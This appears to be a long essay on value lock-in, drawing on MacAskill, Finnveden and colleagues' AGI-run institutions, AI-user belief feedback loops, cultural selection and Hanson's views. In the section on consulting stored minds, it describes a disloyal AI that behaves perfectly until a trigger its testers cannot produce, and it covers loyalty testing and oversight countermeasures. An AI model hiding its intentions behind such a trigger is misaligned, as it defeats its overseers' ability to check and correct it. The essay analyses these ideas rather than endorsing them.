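1. They could easily have gone otherwise.
2. They last for a meaningful share of civilisation's lifetime, if that lifetime is long.
3. They predictably change the expected value of the future, even very far ahead.

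He calls this combination persistent path-dependence, and thinks that events in our lifetimes are fairly likely to produce it.

MacAskill argues that constant change in the past doesn't mean constant change in the future. A roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins, but it always ends up in one slot. New technology might similarly settle civilisation's course, for instance by letting rulers live for ever or institutions enforce their rules indefinitely. He expects the variance in the future's value (how widely its possible values are spread) to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover.

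One can object that MacAskill supports the first two conditions much better than the third. If the variance falls, something important has been settled, but we may have had no way of knowing which outcome to prefer. Suppose the world must choose between two permanent constitutions, one leading to a future worth 80 and the other to a future worth 20. The choice matters, but someone who can't tell them apart can do no better than an expected value of 50. Immortal rulers raise the same difficulty, because they might entrench their mistakes for ever or might have time to learn from them.

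But the third condition doesn't require much foresight. Someone with a 60 per cent chance of picking the better constitution would raise the expected value from 50 to 56, and the improvement would be permanent. MacAskill also gives good reasons to expect a permanent global dictatorship to be worse than the alternatives. People who seek that much power are more likely than most to be sadistic, narcissistic or psychopathic, and a dictator need never listen to opposing moral arguments. Dictatorship would also prevent moral trade. It is much harder to say which countries should lead the world or how to divide up other star systems. A treaty on space signed now might stop people who knew more from writing a better one later.

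## Lock-in through AGI-run institutions

Persistence scepticism depends on values never becoming much harder to change. The most detailed case that they could comes from Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), who argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that AGI would make it possible to build institutions that faithfully pursue almost any chosen set of values for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

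### A sharp fall in uncertainty

Under Finnveden and colleagues' definition, a feature of civilisation becomes locked in at a particular time if there was "notable uncertainty" about its long-run form before then and much less afterwards, because far fewer possibilities still have a non-trivial probability.

Global value lock-in applies this to values. Before it happens, powerful actors might end up with many different values. Afterwards, they all hold values from a much smaller range, and none is at all likely to adopt values outside it. The lock-in is permanent if it lasts as long as the civilisation does. Finnveden and colleagues also count a lock-in that ends sooner, provided it lasts for millions of years and makes a substantial difference to the value of the long-run future.

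Suppose ten ideologies each have a 10 per cent chance of guiding the world a million years from now. Suppose also that next year the great powers sign a treaty that gives two of them a 49 per cent chance each and leaves the other eight to share the remaining 2 per cent. The treaty would lock in the world's values, even though nobody could yet say which of the two would win.

Lock-in could also be defined, perhaps more simply, as a state that nobody can leave. Ord's definition in *The Precipice* (2020) is close to this, since it requires key aspects of the future to be almost impossible to change. A state that nobody can leave also fits the definition based on uncertainty, but only for the features it fixes. If humanity could never leave the solar system, its location would be locked in, but its values might keep changing.

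The two definitions give different results for a ruler who could change course but won't. An immortal dictator could abolish the state religion tomorrow, so the religion is not impossible to change. But if the dictator almost certainly never will, hardly any uncertainty remains about the world's religion. MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, published by Forethought, treats such cases as central examples of lock-in, so a definition that excludes them is too narrow.

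Finnveden and colleagues' definition of lock-in also covers a society stuck in a cycle. If a country alternated for ever between 50 years of democracy and 50 years of military rule, neither would persist, but every other form of government would be ruled out. A definition that required a society's present state to be very likely to persist would exclude this case.

Their definition has some drawbacks. It sets no threshold for "notable" uncertainty, so there is no sharp line between lock-in and weaker kinds of lasting influence. Finnveden and colleagues accept that it also doesn't distinguish a rash decision to freeze today's opinions from a thoughtful society that remains open to argument but has already heard most of the arguments. Even convergence on the moral truth would count as value lock-in. The uncertainty also has to be about which outcomes are still possible, not just about what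 people know, because a historian who discovered that we had been heading for dictatorship all along would reduce our uncertainty without locking anything in.

### What the argument assumes

Finnveden and colleagues assume that AI can do every relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, including intellectual work and economically important physical work done by robots. They don't assume superintelligence. They also don't claim that lock-in would be feasible as soon as AGI arrived, because sufficiently stable AI might take longer to develop.

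Given AGI, they make three claims:

1. People could preserve a detailed specification of their values far into the future without losing any information.
2. With enough investment, they could build institutions, staffed by AGI, that competently pursued those values until something outside stopped them or the values themselves required them to stop.
3. If most of the great powers, economic and military, jointly created an institution of this kind and let it arm itself against outside threats, it could last for millions of years or more.

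### Preserving values without error

Writing preserves only part of what people think. We can read the Bible, but we can't ask the people who wrote it about cloning. A computer could preserve a whole mind, which could then answer questions about cases nobody had foreseen. The mind might be an emulation, which is a working copy of a human brain, or an AI that had spent years discussing difficult cases with the institution's founders.

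Stored data can decay, but computers can correct the errors. The simplest method is to keep several copies and use the value that most of them hold. Suppose each copy of a bit (a 0 or a 1) has a 1 per cent chance of flipping in any year, and a computer compares the copies annually and corrects any that differ from the majority. With three copies, the majority will be wrong about once in 3,400 years. With 21 copies, the chance of a mistake in a million years is about three in 100 billion. A mind would contain an enormous number of bits, but every two extra copies cut the risk more than 25-fold, and real hardware is much more reliable than in this example.

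The same method works for calculations. Several machines perform each step, and the most common answer goes into the next step. A calculation of w steps then needs enough hardware for roughly w × log(w) steps. Protecting a calculation of a million trillion steps therefore takes only 1.5 times as much hardware per step as protecting one of a trillion steps.

This assumes that errors are independent. A meteor that hits a computer destroys every copy inside it, so the institution would need copies in many distant places. It would then lose its founding values only if a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate act destroyed every copy. This part of the argument relies on well-understood engineering and is hard to dispute.

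### Consulting the original copies

To act on even a perfect record of its founders' values, the institution would need AI systems aligned with those values, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that. Finnveden and colleagues argue that lock-in requires only a fairly easy version of alignment. The AI need not be more intelligent than a human, or compete with less cautious designs, because a dominant institution could ban those designs and test its own for as long as it liked. The AI's values need only be close to the founders', since the alternative is to hand power to many future generations of humans, each of which might change those values.

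They think that if alignment still proved too hard, the likely result would be a world run by misaligned AI rather than a return to ordinary human politics. This is a fair warning about safety, but it doesn't support the claim that people could lock in whichever values they chose.

An aligned AI's values might also change as it learns. Humans seem to store their values in a mixture of habits, intuitions and patterns of thought, so new experiences can alter them. If AGI is similar, perfect storage won't prevent value drift, because error correction protects against hardware faults but not against the effects of learning.

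The proposed solution is to start fresh copies of the stored minds whenever a difficult question comes up, tell them what they need to know, and ask for their judgment. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they had meant by the Constitution. The presentation of a case can affect the verdict, so different copies would hear the evidence in different orders and then discuss it.

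Most of the institution's AI systems would do routine work. They would aim to do whatever the original minds would recommend, and the institution would often reset them to a state it had already tested. It could not do this as often with an AI researcher that needed years of experience, so copies with less exposure to the subject would check each new design. Other AI systems would test the workers' loyalty in simulated crises and examine their internal computations.

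A disloyal AI could pass such tests by behaving perfectly until it received a signal that its testers could not produce, such as the prime factors of a number too large for them to factorise. Finnveden and colleagues suggest close supervision whenever such an unfamiliar input appears, together with tools for reading an AI's intentions directly. They think it more likely than not that an institution willing to pay for it could eventually build AI transparent enough for this. They also accept that repeatedly resetting and testing AI systems could seriously wrong them if they have morally important interests, but an unscrupulous ruler might do it anyway.

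### New evidence and shifting concepts

A harder objection is that even a perfectly preserved goal may not determine what to do. Suppose the founders want every person to have one vote. Ten thousand years later, some citizens can split into a thousand copies and merge again the next day. The founders never decided whether a temporary copy is a person. Their stored minds could rule on it, but they would first have to learn about a very unfamiliar world, and doing so might change what they cared about.

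Finnveden and colleagues reply that whether such a change counts as drift depends on the goal, and that drift can have detectable signs. An uninformed copy might hear a fair summary of an informed copy's reasoning and object that it broke a rule they had never wanted to break. Or the copies' verdict might depend on the order in which they heard the arguments, even though they thought the order should be irrelevant. If the problem persisted, the institution could choose a safe but not ideal option and keep the troublesome argument away from its AI systems. At the extreme, it could stop all philosophical inquiry, or all technological and social change, to avoid ever facing a question its founders had not considered.

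This makes stability more plausible, but limits which values could be stable. An institution that only wants people to worship a particular god could ban philosophy without giving up anything it cares about, but one that wants to do whatever is morally best needs philosophy to find out what that is. Finnveden and colleagues accept that if reflection from very different starting points leads to similar conclusions, their claim that institutions could stabilise many different values holds only for institutions that refuse to investigate some questions.

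The objection also affects what counts as success. If copies of the founders still disagreed after considering every argument, the founders' values would not have determined the answer. A majority vote among the copies would produce one, but it would preserve a decision procedure more than a definite view of what is good.

### Ageing, rebellion, invasion and disaster

States have usually changed because leaders died, supporters rebelled, enemies invaded or circumstances changed. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI could remove each of these causes.

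AI systems would not age, and medicine might prevent ageing in human rulers too. It is unclear how much this alone would achieve. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But according to the researcher Anders Sandberg's analysis, abolishing ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only about four more years. Most dictators evidently lose power for reasons other than ageing, so a longer life would matter much more for a ruler already safe from rebellion.

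Rulers today depend on soldiers, officials and workers who might refuse to obey. If loyal AI systems did all the essential jobs, a strike or mutiny would not threaten the regime, and rebels would have to defeat a larger and better-armed opponent. The regime could also assign a separate AI to watch each person. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight computer chips that together probably matched or exceeded the processing power of a human brain. At that price, one watcher per person would have cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times world economic output. But the price of computing has historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. After a 300-fold fall, each watcher would cost about $290 a year.

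Such close surveillance may not be necessary. Finnveden and colleagues think it might be enough to stop people from acquiring weapons of mass destruction, building a rival power or escaping into space. They are most uncertain about computer security, since a very centralised world might be vulnerable to a single attack.

Outside powers can also end a regime or force it to change. The Allies defeated Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years. Japan had almost given up guns, but took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. A world government would have no foreign enemies, at least until it met aliens, which Finnveden and colleagues expect to take billions of years.

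New technology can also undermine old values. Farming led people to live in larger groups and probably made them more accepting of hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. This source of change would disappear at technological maturity, when civilisation has invented every important technology. MacAskill adds that the pace of change should slow before then, as fewer inventions remain. Better forecasting would also make rulers less likely to lose power by mistake.

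Natural disasters are a smaller problem. Ord puts the risk that they will cause an existential catastrophe at about 1 in 10,000 per century. Even if that risk never fell, a civilisation would have a 37 per cent chance of surviving natural disasters for a million years. An AI civilisation should do much better, because asteroids and volcanoes mainly threaten humanity by filling the sky with dust and killing crops. Computers don't need crops, and they could run on nuclear power instead of sunlight. To outlast the Earth, the institution would have to settle other star systems and take error-corrected copies of its values there.

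Finnveden and colleagues find the arguments about preserving information and preventing disruption solid. They are less sure that an institution could keep its AI systems faithful, because they can't rule out every possible source of drift. They are most confident that stability could last for millions of years on Earth, since a civilisation could achieve that by stagnating completely. They think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years if aliens don't interfere.

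They don't argue that anyone will build such an institution. Perhaps hardly anyone would want one they couldn't later change, and perhaps most people would come to similar views after enough thought. They also don't claim that stability requires great effort. Values might stabilise without anyone planning it if people lived forever, could easily align AI with any goal and had no important technologies left to discover.

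### Immortality, designed successors and self-modification

MacAskill describes several other ways today's values could last. One is for the people who hold them to stay alive. He imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s, or training an AI to imitate him closely, and then filling the Politburo, the army and the police with copies of himself. Everyone in a position to overthrow him would then share his outlook.

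Rulers who did die could design their successors. Most future minds will probably be digital, and their makers may be able to choose what those minds want. Parents might eventually be able to do the same for biological children. A dictator whose citizens had all been created to love the regime would not need secret police.

Parents could produce a similar result in a free society by giving their children the moral views they thought were right. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances when older scientists die and a new generation grows up with better ideas. If moral progress works the same way, it might stop once each generation could choose the opinions of the next. But this would require parents to choose their own opinions for their children. Some might prefer their children to be more open-minded than they are, which would keep change possible.

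People might also modify their own beliefs and desires directly. A religious believer could make their faith immune to evidence, and a party member could prove their loyalty by making it irreversible. MacAskill expects the pressure to do this to extend well beyond extremists. In a community that considers some opinion disgusting, people might want proof that their neighbours could never come to hold it. Even a modest change could be permanent if it prevented its own reversal. For example, someone could give themselves a desire to obey a certain teacher and to keep having that desire.

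For most people, this would fix only their own values. Global value lock-in would require those who made such changes to hold power for a very long time, or enough people to make similar changes. It is more likely if a few people hold most of the power, because a few irreversible decisions could then be enough to cause it.

### Whether the great powers would have to agree

In Finnveden and colleagues' third claim, most of the world's powers agree to create the institution. Schliesser objected that this comes close to assuming world peace, and thought it utopian to expect this while climate change puts countries under growing stress.

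Voluntary agreement on a single set of values does seem very unlikely. But Finnveden and colleagues used the agreement to show that lock-in would be feasible in at least one situation, and there are other routes to it. MacAskill thinks that AI could speed up technological progress so much that a small lead becomes decisive. The leading country or alliance would then not need its rivals' consent. This fits Schliesser's own observation that most of MacAskill's historical examples of lasting values involve conquest.

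Rivals could also make a binding agreement without adopting a common set of values. Two countries might sign a treaty and build all their military and police AI systems to obey it, with each side inspecting the other's systems. Neither would have to trust the other's future leaders. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Moorhouse, adds that a country might bind itself without a treaty. For example, it could irrevocably commit to retaliating against an attack with weapons of mass destruction, even if retaliating would harm itself.

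The treaty would work only if inspectors could tell what an AI was really trying to do, which is an unsolved problem. The treaty would also contain only what both sides wanted, so rivals might fix a border or ban a weapon forever while leaving each country free to change its religion or form of government.

Power might also stay divided because nobody can conquer anyone else. Castles and trenches once favoured defenders, but attackers eventually found ways to overcome them. If star systems turn out to be much easier to defend than to attack, even with the most advanced technology possible, whoever settles one first could keep it indefinitely. MacAskill thinks the race to settle them might begin soon after AGI. He estimates that the sun emits enough energy in minutes or hours to send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in our galaxy and every other galaxy we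 could reach. Each craft could carry an AGI and tiny robots that would build an industrial base on arrival.

The rules for dividing up space would then matter for as long as the stars lasted. If settlers could keep whatever they reached first, the most powerful groups at the time would own nearly everything. An auction would favour the richest. Later owners might sell or give away some of their star systems, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the initial one.

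Secure ownership wouldn't stop the owners from changing their minds. To lock in their values as well, they would have to live for ever without changing, design successors who agreed with them, or leave an AGI-run institution in charge. Schliesser's view of the Warring States suggests that divided power kept values open to change in the past. Those states were constantly at risk of conquest, so they had reason to look for better ideas. Divided power would no longer have this effect if secure owners locked in their values, because a thousand impregnable star systems could each keep a different ideology for ever.

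Schliesser also argued that technology can be neutral between competing values, so advanced technology need not make everyone's values the same. Values can be locked in while they still differ. If AI served every ideology equally well, nobody would lose power by keeping unfashionable values, so each owner would have one less reason to change theirs.

### Lock-in escape velocity

Nobody would need all this technology at the start. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can be fairly sure of staying in power for only 10 years. They use that time to make themselves secure for another 20, then use those 20 to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity", because leaders who keep extending their rule faster than it runs out may never lose power.

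The leaders' chance of keeping power depends heavily on whether each period is safer than the last. If every period is twice as long as the one before, they need 17 periods to pass a million years. With a 10 per cent chance of losing power in each period, they have only a 17 per cent chance of lasting that long. If the risk instead halves each time, from 10 per cent to 5 per cent to 2.5 per cent and so on, the chance is 81 per cent, and it hardly falls however long they continue, because most of the danger comes in the first few periods.

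Leaders could also lock in more over time. They might first secure only their own positions, then fix certain laws, and only much later settle what the distant future should be like. The point of no return might therefore come long before anyone could build an institution that lasts forever.

MacAskill even suggests that the founders of the United States may have passed it. Some of their liberal values have lasted about 250 years in recognisable form. If the United States were the first to develop superintelligence and then helped to create AGI-run institutions based on those values, the founders would have shaped the very long-term future. But they could not have planned for a race to build AI, so this would show that people can have lasting influence, not that they can predict it.

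### How much could be settled this century

MacAskill expects about a third of the variance in the future's value to disappear this century. Suppose, for example, that the future's value has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 30, so its variance is 900. If an event this century is equally likely to lead to futures worth 33 or 67 on average, learning which happened would reduce the variance by about 300. The standard deviation would still be about 25, so most of the uncertainty about the future's value would remain.

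The estimate is also consistent with a one-in-three chance that everything gets settled this century and a two-in-three chance that nothing does, since that would reduce the variance by a third in expectation. MacAskill doesn't derive the figure from a model, so it is best read as a rough statement of how seriously he takes lock-in.

It depends partly on when AGI arrives, and forecasts differ by decades:

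- In late 2026, about 1,900 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected AGI in April 2030, according to Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*.
- Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, predicted that 2027 would probably bring AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They put the chance of AI that could automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent.
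- The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives later dates, from a survey in April and May. The median expert saw an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100. If that happened, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction.

These forecasts use different definitions. For example, the survey's definition allows AGI to cost up to five times as much as human labour, while Finnveden and colleagues assume that it costs no more than a human. The later dates may also be too cautious. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that experts had underestimated it and superforecasters had underestimated it even more. The difference between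 2030 and 2050 matters little for MacAskill's estimate, since both leave at least half a century for lock-in to happen, but it matters much more to anyone who hopes to have good institutions ready before AGI arrives.

### From feasible to likely

In *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), Karnofsky called lock-in one of the two weakest parts of his argument that this century could be the most important in history. He accepted that technology could remove many sources of change, including death, natural disasters and a government's inability to monitor its population. The wish for improvement, another source of change, might fade when little remained to improve. But competition between societies could persist, because a government with complete control at home could still have enemies abroad, and better technology would help those enemies too.

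Karnofsky thinks competition might end if one society gained an overwhelming lead, if the great powers divided up the galaxy, or if space settlements proved easy to defend. It might instead continue and favour beings that did little except work and gather resources, an objection Robin Hanson has raised. A third possibility is a world that stays free and unpredictable, perhaps because people deliberately prevent the other two outcomes. Karnofsky argues that if events this century determine which of these futures we get, this century will be extremely important even if nothing gets locked in. That seems right, but it is a different claim, because the values people hold now might still have no lasting effect.

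Another reason to expect eventual lock-in is that societies can still lock in their values later if they have not yet done so, but rarely reverse lock-in once it happens. If each century brought a 0.1 per cent chance of entering a permanently stable state, the chance of entering one within a million years would be more than 99.99 per cent. The chance could stay at zero only if something reliably prevented lock-in, which Finnveden and colleagues point out would itself be a kind of stability.

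But this argument doesn't show when lock-in will happen. If the chance of lock-in is 0.1 per cent a century, the average wait is 100,000 years, and by then the effects of our efforts to improve values might have disappeared. Lock-in has to come fairly soon for us to have influence, so the case depends on what people will want to do once AGI makes lock-in possible.

MacAskill thinks some of them will try. Rulers have often gone to great lengths to suppress rival beliefs. Between 1209 and 1229, a crusade launched by Pope Innocent III killed about 200,000 Cathars, members of an unorthodox Christian sect in southern France, and by 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe. Whatever people value, power helps them protect it, and they may think it reckless to let their enemies take over later.

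Finnveden and colleagues add that AGI might speed up politics so much that people would live through many wars and upheavals in a single lifetime. They might then want much more stability just to survive, and once they had it, extending it might take little extra effort. People who distrusted dictators could also want permanent rules, for example to prevent anyone from ever using weapons that could end civilisation.

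These are good reasons to expect people to seek power and security, but weaker reasons to expect them to lock in their values. Some rulers do want their own faith to prevail, as Mary I of England did when she burned Protestants and Elizabeth I did when she later executed Catholics. But many leaders want to stay in office without caring what anyone believes in a million years, and such a leader might live forever and change their mind many times. Competition for power is likely to have some lasting effects, such as on who controls which resources. Whether it also leads to value lock-in depends on how many of the winners would use AGI to stop themselves from changing their minds.

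### Feedback between AI models and their users

Values might also become entrenched without anyone intending it. AI models learn from what people write, and people learn from the models' output. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) investigates whether this loop could make a population settle on false beliefs. It defines lock-in as the irreversible entrenchment of a belief, which is narrower than the definition based on uncertainty.

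In their mathematical model, one AI and N − 1 people try to estimate a quantity. Each person makes their own measurements and also hears the AI's estimate, which combines everyone's opinions. People don't realise that it already includes their own view, so they count the same evidence twice. The AI then learns from their inflated confidence and passes it on to everybody.

Let λ₁ be how much weight the AI gives to each person's stated confidence, and λ₂ how much weight each person gives to the AI's. A value of 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. The group becomes permanently confident in a false answer if

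(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With 100 people, the condition is met if both weights are above 0.1. In simulations, the group found the truth when the left side was 0.9, but settled on a wrong answer in all 15 runs when it was 1.1. The condition may be harder to meet than this suggests, because people and AI systems may give each opinion less weight as the group grows. The model also leaves out anything the AI learns from other sources.

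Qiu and colleagues then simulated the loop in ordinary language. A small AI model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played 100 people with opinions on four questions from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. It also played a trusted authority, which read everyone's opinions and announced a summary. After repeated consultation, opinions on all four questions gathered near one end of the scale. This shows that the loop can work with arguments as well as numbers. But the participants were AI agents told to trust the authority, and they received no new evidence from the world.

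The evidence about real people comes from 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over about a year. Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of the users' ideas about morality, politics and religion. It fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of the cheaper GPT-3.5-turbo.

Qiu and colleagues also tested whether the trend turned downwards when the website switched to a new version of a model, which might have learned from more recent human writing. On their main measure, it did after all three switches they could study, though some other measures gave no clear result for one switch. When they followed the most active 1 per cent of users, new versions were associated with less variety on all six measures, but only two of the results were statistically significant. They call the evidence preliminary and don't know what caused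 the drops.

This is far from permanent lock-in. The data cover one year, and people who raise a narrower range of subjects with a chatbot don't necessarily come to share the same values. Nothing in the results suggests the change is irreversible. A later model could encourage more variety, and users could consult other sources or stop using chatbots. The AGI-run institution that Finnveden and colleagues describe could shut off such sources of change, whereas today's chatbots keep learning from a public that nobody controls.

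## Value drift and cultural selection

If nobody locks values in, they will probably keep changing, often in ways that nobody chose. Foragers, for example, did not collectively decide to become farmers or to live under kings. This drift may be random, but it can also have a direction. Values tend to spread if they help the people who hold them have more children, get richer, win wars or attract imitators, whether or not the values are good.

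### Selection among cultures

Darwinian selection requires a trait that varies, passes from one holder to another, and affects how well its holders survive and reproduce. Many customs meet these conditions, as genes do. In *Longtermism and Cultural Evolution*, a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), Vallinder gives the example of hunters who use arrows of different lengths. Those whose arrows work best catch more prey, and their neighbours copy the design.

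Genes almost always come from parents, but people can also pick up values from friends, teachers or television, so culture can change much faster. People tend to conform. If 60 per cent of the people around you hold a view, you may be more than 60 per cent likely to adopt it. Conformity makes the members of a group more alike while keeping groups different, so whole sets of values can compete.

Birth rates affect which values spread if children keep their parents' values. The sociologist Rodney Stark, whom Vallinder cites, estimates that the number of Christians grew from about 1,000 in AD 40 to 34 million in AD 350, or about 40 per cent per decade. Stark thinks it helped that Christians had more children, refused to kill newborn girls and cared for one another during two plagues. Today the Amish and Haredi Jews have very large families. A group of 400,000 people that doubled every 20 years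 would pass eight billion in less than 300 years. But if couples have six children and half the children leave the group, it grows no faster than a group where couples have three and all of them stay. Vallinder cites an assessment that growth may be slowing in some of these groups.

Conquest can destroy a group or force its survivors to adopt the victors' values. Groups also gain when migrants join them or outsiders imitate them, as when a new country borrows the constitution of a successful one. Competition between groups can encourage new ideas. In early modern Europe, thinkers who faced persecution in one state could often move to another, and rulers competed for skilled people.

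Selection creates a problem for anyone trying to improve the world's values. A value that helps its holders compete may persist, but it would probably have spread eventually anyway, so its contingency is low. A value that puts its holders at a disadvantage is more contingent but less likely to persist. As Vallinder points out, efforts to prevent extinction in the near future largely avoid this problem, because their effects don't depend on any particular value surviving competition.

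Selection therefore gives persistence sceptics a mechanism they need, because it could pull values back after somebody improves them. But it acts only on differences that affect competition. If two moral outlooks make people equally productive, fertile and well defended, selection won't favour either, and a reformer's choice between them could last.

### Why the patient get rich

Saving also affects whose values have influence, since wealth buys power. Suppose that Mira and Tom each have $100,000 and earn 5 per cent a year after inflation. Mira reinvests four-fifths of this income, so her fortune grows by 4 per cent a year. Tom reinvests one-fifth, so his grows by 1 per cent. If their heirs do the same, Mira's family will have about $5 million after a century and Tom's about $270,000. After three centuries, Mira's will have almost $13 billion and Tom's about $2 million. Even if Mira had started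 with $1,000, her family would be about 65 times as rich as Tom's by then.

The philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey conjectured in 1928 that the most patient households would eventually own everything. *On Ramseyʼs conjecture* (Mitra and Sorger, 2013) proved that these households come to own all the capital in a simple economy where nobody can borrow. As patient households save, capital becomes more plentiful and the return on it falls, until only the most patient think it worth holding.

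In real families, patience is less consistent from one generation to the next. *Heterogeneous time preference and the distribution of wealth* (Andolfatto and Redekop, 1998) models an economy in which people die and leave their money to heirs whose patience varies at random. In this model, patient people are still richer on average, but they no longer own everything. *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation* (Bouché and Pakhnin, 2025) finds that public debt, a tax on wages or a subsidy for capital can also leave less patient people with a share of the capital.

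Patience may also spread through birth rates. Stefanski and Trew (2019) cite evidence that patience tends to run in families and that patient people have more children. They suggest this could help explain why real interest rates on safe loans have fallen over thousands of years.

According to Vallinder, Robin Hanson has predicted that people who explicitly care about the distant future will eventually dominate it. The prediction assumes that planning far ahead will become easier. Chimpanzees and ravens can plan tool use a few hours ahead, farmers plan for a year, and some institutions plan for several. Vallinder admits that these are few examples to extrapolate from. There is also evidence that more patient countries are richer, but patience and wealth might each cause the other.

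This prediction may encourage longtermists, since people who cared about the distant future would presumably try to prevent extinction, but patience doesn't determine what people want. Someone who hopes to fill a galaxy with shrines in a million years may be as patient as someone who hopes to fill it with flourishing people. Hanson also expects future beings to value having as many descendants as possible for its own sake, because those who plan for this will have more descendants.

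Spending on good causes also leaves less to save. Suppose another family starts with the same sum as Mira's and invests in the same way, but gives 1 per cent of its fortune to good causes every year. Its wealth grows by 3 per cent a year rather than 4, and after three centuries it has about an eighteenth as much as Mira's family. The family could avoid this by giving later. Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, found that patient funders often do best to invest everything for a long time before spending any of it. But if the competition never ends, the family will always have a reason to postpone giving.

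### Bostrom on competition

Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) explores where unrestricted competition might lead, and describes two ways in which evolution could fail to keep producing more worthwhile forms of life. Bostrom called the opposing assumption the Panglossian view. It holds that evolution will continue to produce such forms of life because it has already produced minds capable of love, humour and art.

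In the first, people upload their minds to computers and can then copy or modify them. An uploaded accountant might stop doing arithmetic and buy it from a specialised program instead. Uploads could outsource other mental abilities too, until firms assembled workers from efficient standard parts, none of which was a person. The economy might be far more complex and productive than today's, with nobody conscious in it.

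In the second, minds remain conscious but do nothing except work. Play, music and conversation take time, and they may have survived partly because they showed others that a person was healthy, clever or trustworthy. If employers and allies could inspect a mind directly, such displays would waste resources, and minds that still enjoyed them would lose out to minds that only worked.

Bostrom's remedy was a *singleton*, a world order with only one decision-making power at the highest level. It could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or an AI, and it could leave most decisions to the people and groups within it. A singleton could use taxes, subsidies or laws to make sure beings with worthwhile lives were not at a disadvantage. A country could not safely do this alone, because the beings it restrained might lose ground to unrestrained ones elsewhere.

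Bostrom was describing possibilities, not making a forecast. People who love music could still do well if they were patient enough to work first and listen later, or if defending property became so easy that slower growth was no longer dangerous. But if he is right about where competition could lead, a civilisation might lose almost everything of value without any disaster that its members would notice.

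Karnofsky thinks continued competition might favour beings that do little except work and gather resources. If it did, competition would produce the same kinds of values wherever it occurred, and so would not keep the future open.

### Hanson on lock-in

In his review *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), Hanson argued that MacAskill had confused two ways values could stop changing. An immortal power with stable values might take over the world and forbid any deviation. Alternatively, competition in a stable environment might make the fittest values the most common.

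Hanson doubts that the first will happen, because immortality doesn't guarantee power or stable values. Until recently, biologists thought that individual bacteria were immortal, yet bacteria compete fiercely. Companies, cities and nations can outlive their members, but their values often change greatly. Software doesn't age either, but it "consistently rots". Hanson thinks that a takeover would require something like a single AI that improved itself so quickly that it overpowered everyone else, which he considers unlikely. Even a power that ruled the Earth for a very long time would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years.

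These examples show that a long life isn't enough. But the institution that Finnveden and colleagues describe would also have error-corrected records and fresh copies of its founders to consult, which no company or city has ever had. The prospect that aliens might eventually end a dictatorship is little comfort, because one that lasted until they arrived would have ruled for more than 3,000 times as long as our species has existed.

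Hanson is more worried about attempts to control the second process. MacAskill suggests international rules to stop any one country from becoming too populous, much as competition law stops a company from dominating a market. Hanson replies that an authority strong enough to enforce such rules, or to make the world pause for a long reflection, could itself lock in values. Competition may eventually make values converge, but he expects convergence much sooner if central powers regulate competition. He suspects many people favour regulation because they think they already know the best values and fear those values would lose.

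Hanson is right that a body set up to prevent lock-in could cause it. But unrestricted competition could cause it too, because one competitor may win. MacAskill notes that if an ideology produced the greatest military power and its followers wanted to eliminate rival ideologies, they could suppress all of them. So whether central control makes lock-in more likely depends on how strong the controlling body would have to be and how likely one competitor is to defeat the rest.

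### AIs as descendants

Hanson thinks that people who fear AI with strange values are mostly afraid of something that would happen anyway. *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, a blog post he wrote in 2023, makes three assumptions:

1. Human cultures can vary enormously.
2. Over the last 100,000 years, cultures have changed at a rate that roughly follows the rate of technological and economic change.
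3. That rate will rise more than 50-fold in the next century or so.

If so, our descendants will soon have very different values even without AI. If culture changed 50 times faster than it does today, 20 years would bring as much change as 1,000 years do now. People might then live alongside younger, more powerful generations who shared few of their values. They might retire on their investments, but only if those generations respected their property, which Hanson admits is far from certain.

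Hanson sees only a few differences between this future and an AI takeover. AIs come from metal and mathematics rather than sex and parenting, a takeover would happen faster, and a single AI would be less likely to respect the property of obsolete humans. One reader replied that Hanson should also have highlighted that everyone dies in the takeover. Hanson had asked how sure we can be that human descendants wouldn't kill earlier generations too. We can't be certain, but parents usually live among children and grandchildren who care about them, and nobody knows whether AIs would care about humans.

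In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), an essay in Quillette, Hanson argued that our fear of AI is an evolutionary mistake. Evolution made us wary of powerful strangers because they might compete with us, but it also favours creatures that support their descendants, even very different ones. For thousands of years, humans have passed on much of their behaviour through culture rather than DNA. We are now teaching AIs to express and value things like laughter, friendship, law and democracy, and they may pass these on to the AIs they build.

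He compares people who want to stop AI with someone who wants to keep everyone on Earth. Space is much bigger than Earth, so the people who live there would eventually outnumber us and might even kill us. Once they existed, we might have reason to take our side against them, but they don't exist yet, and they would be our descendants.

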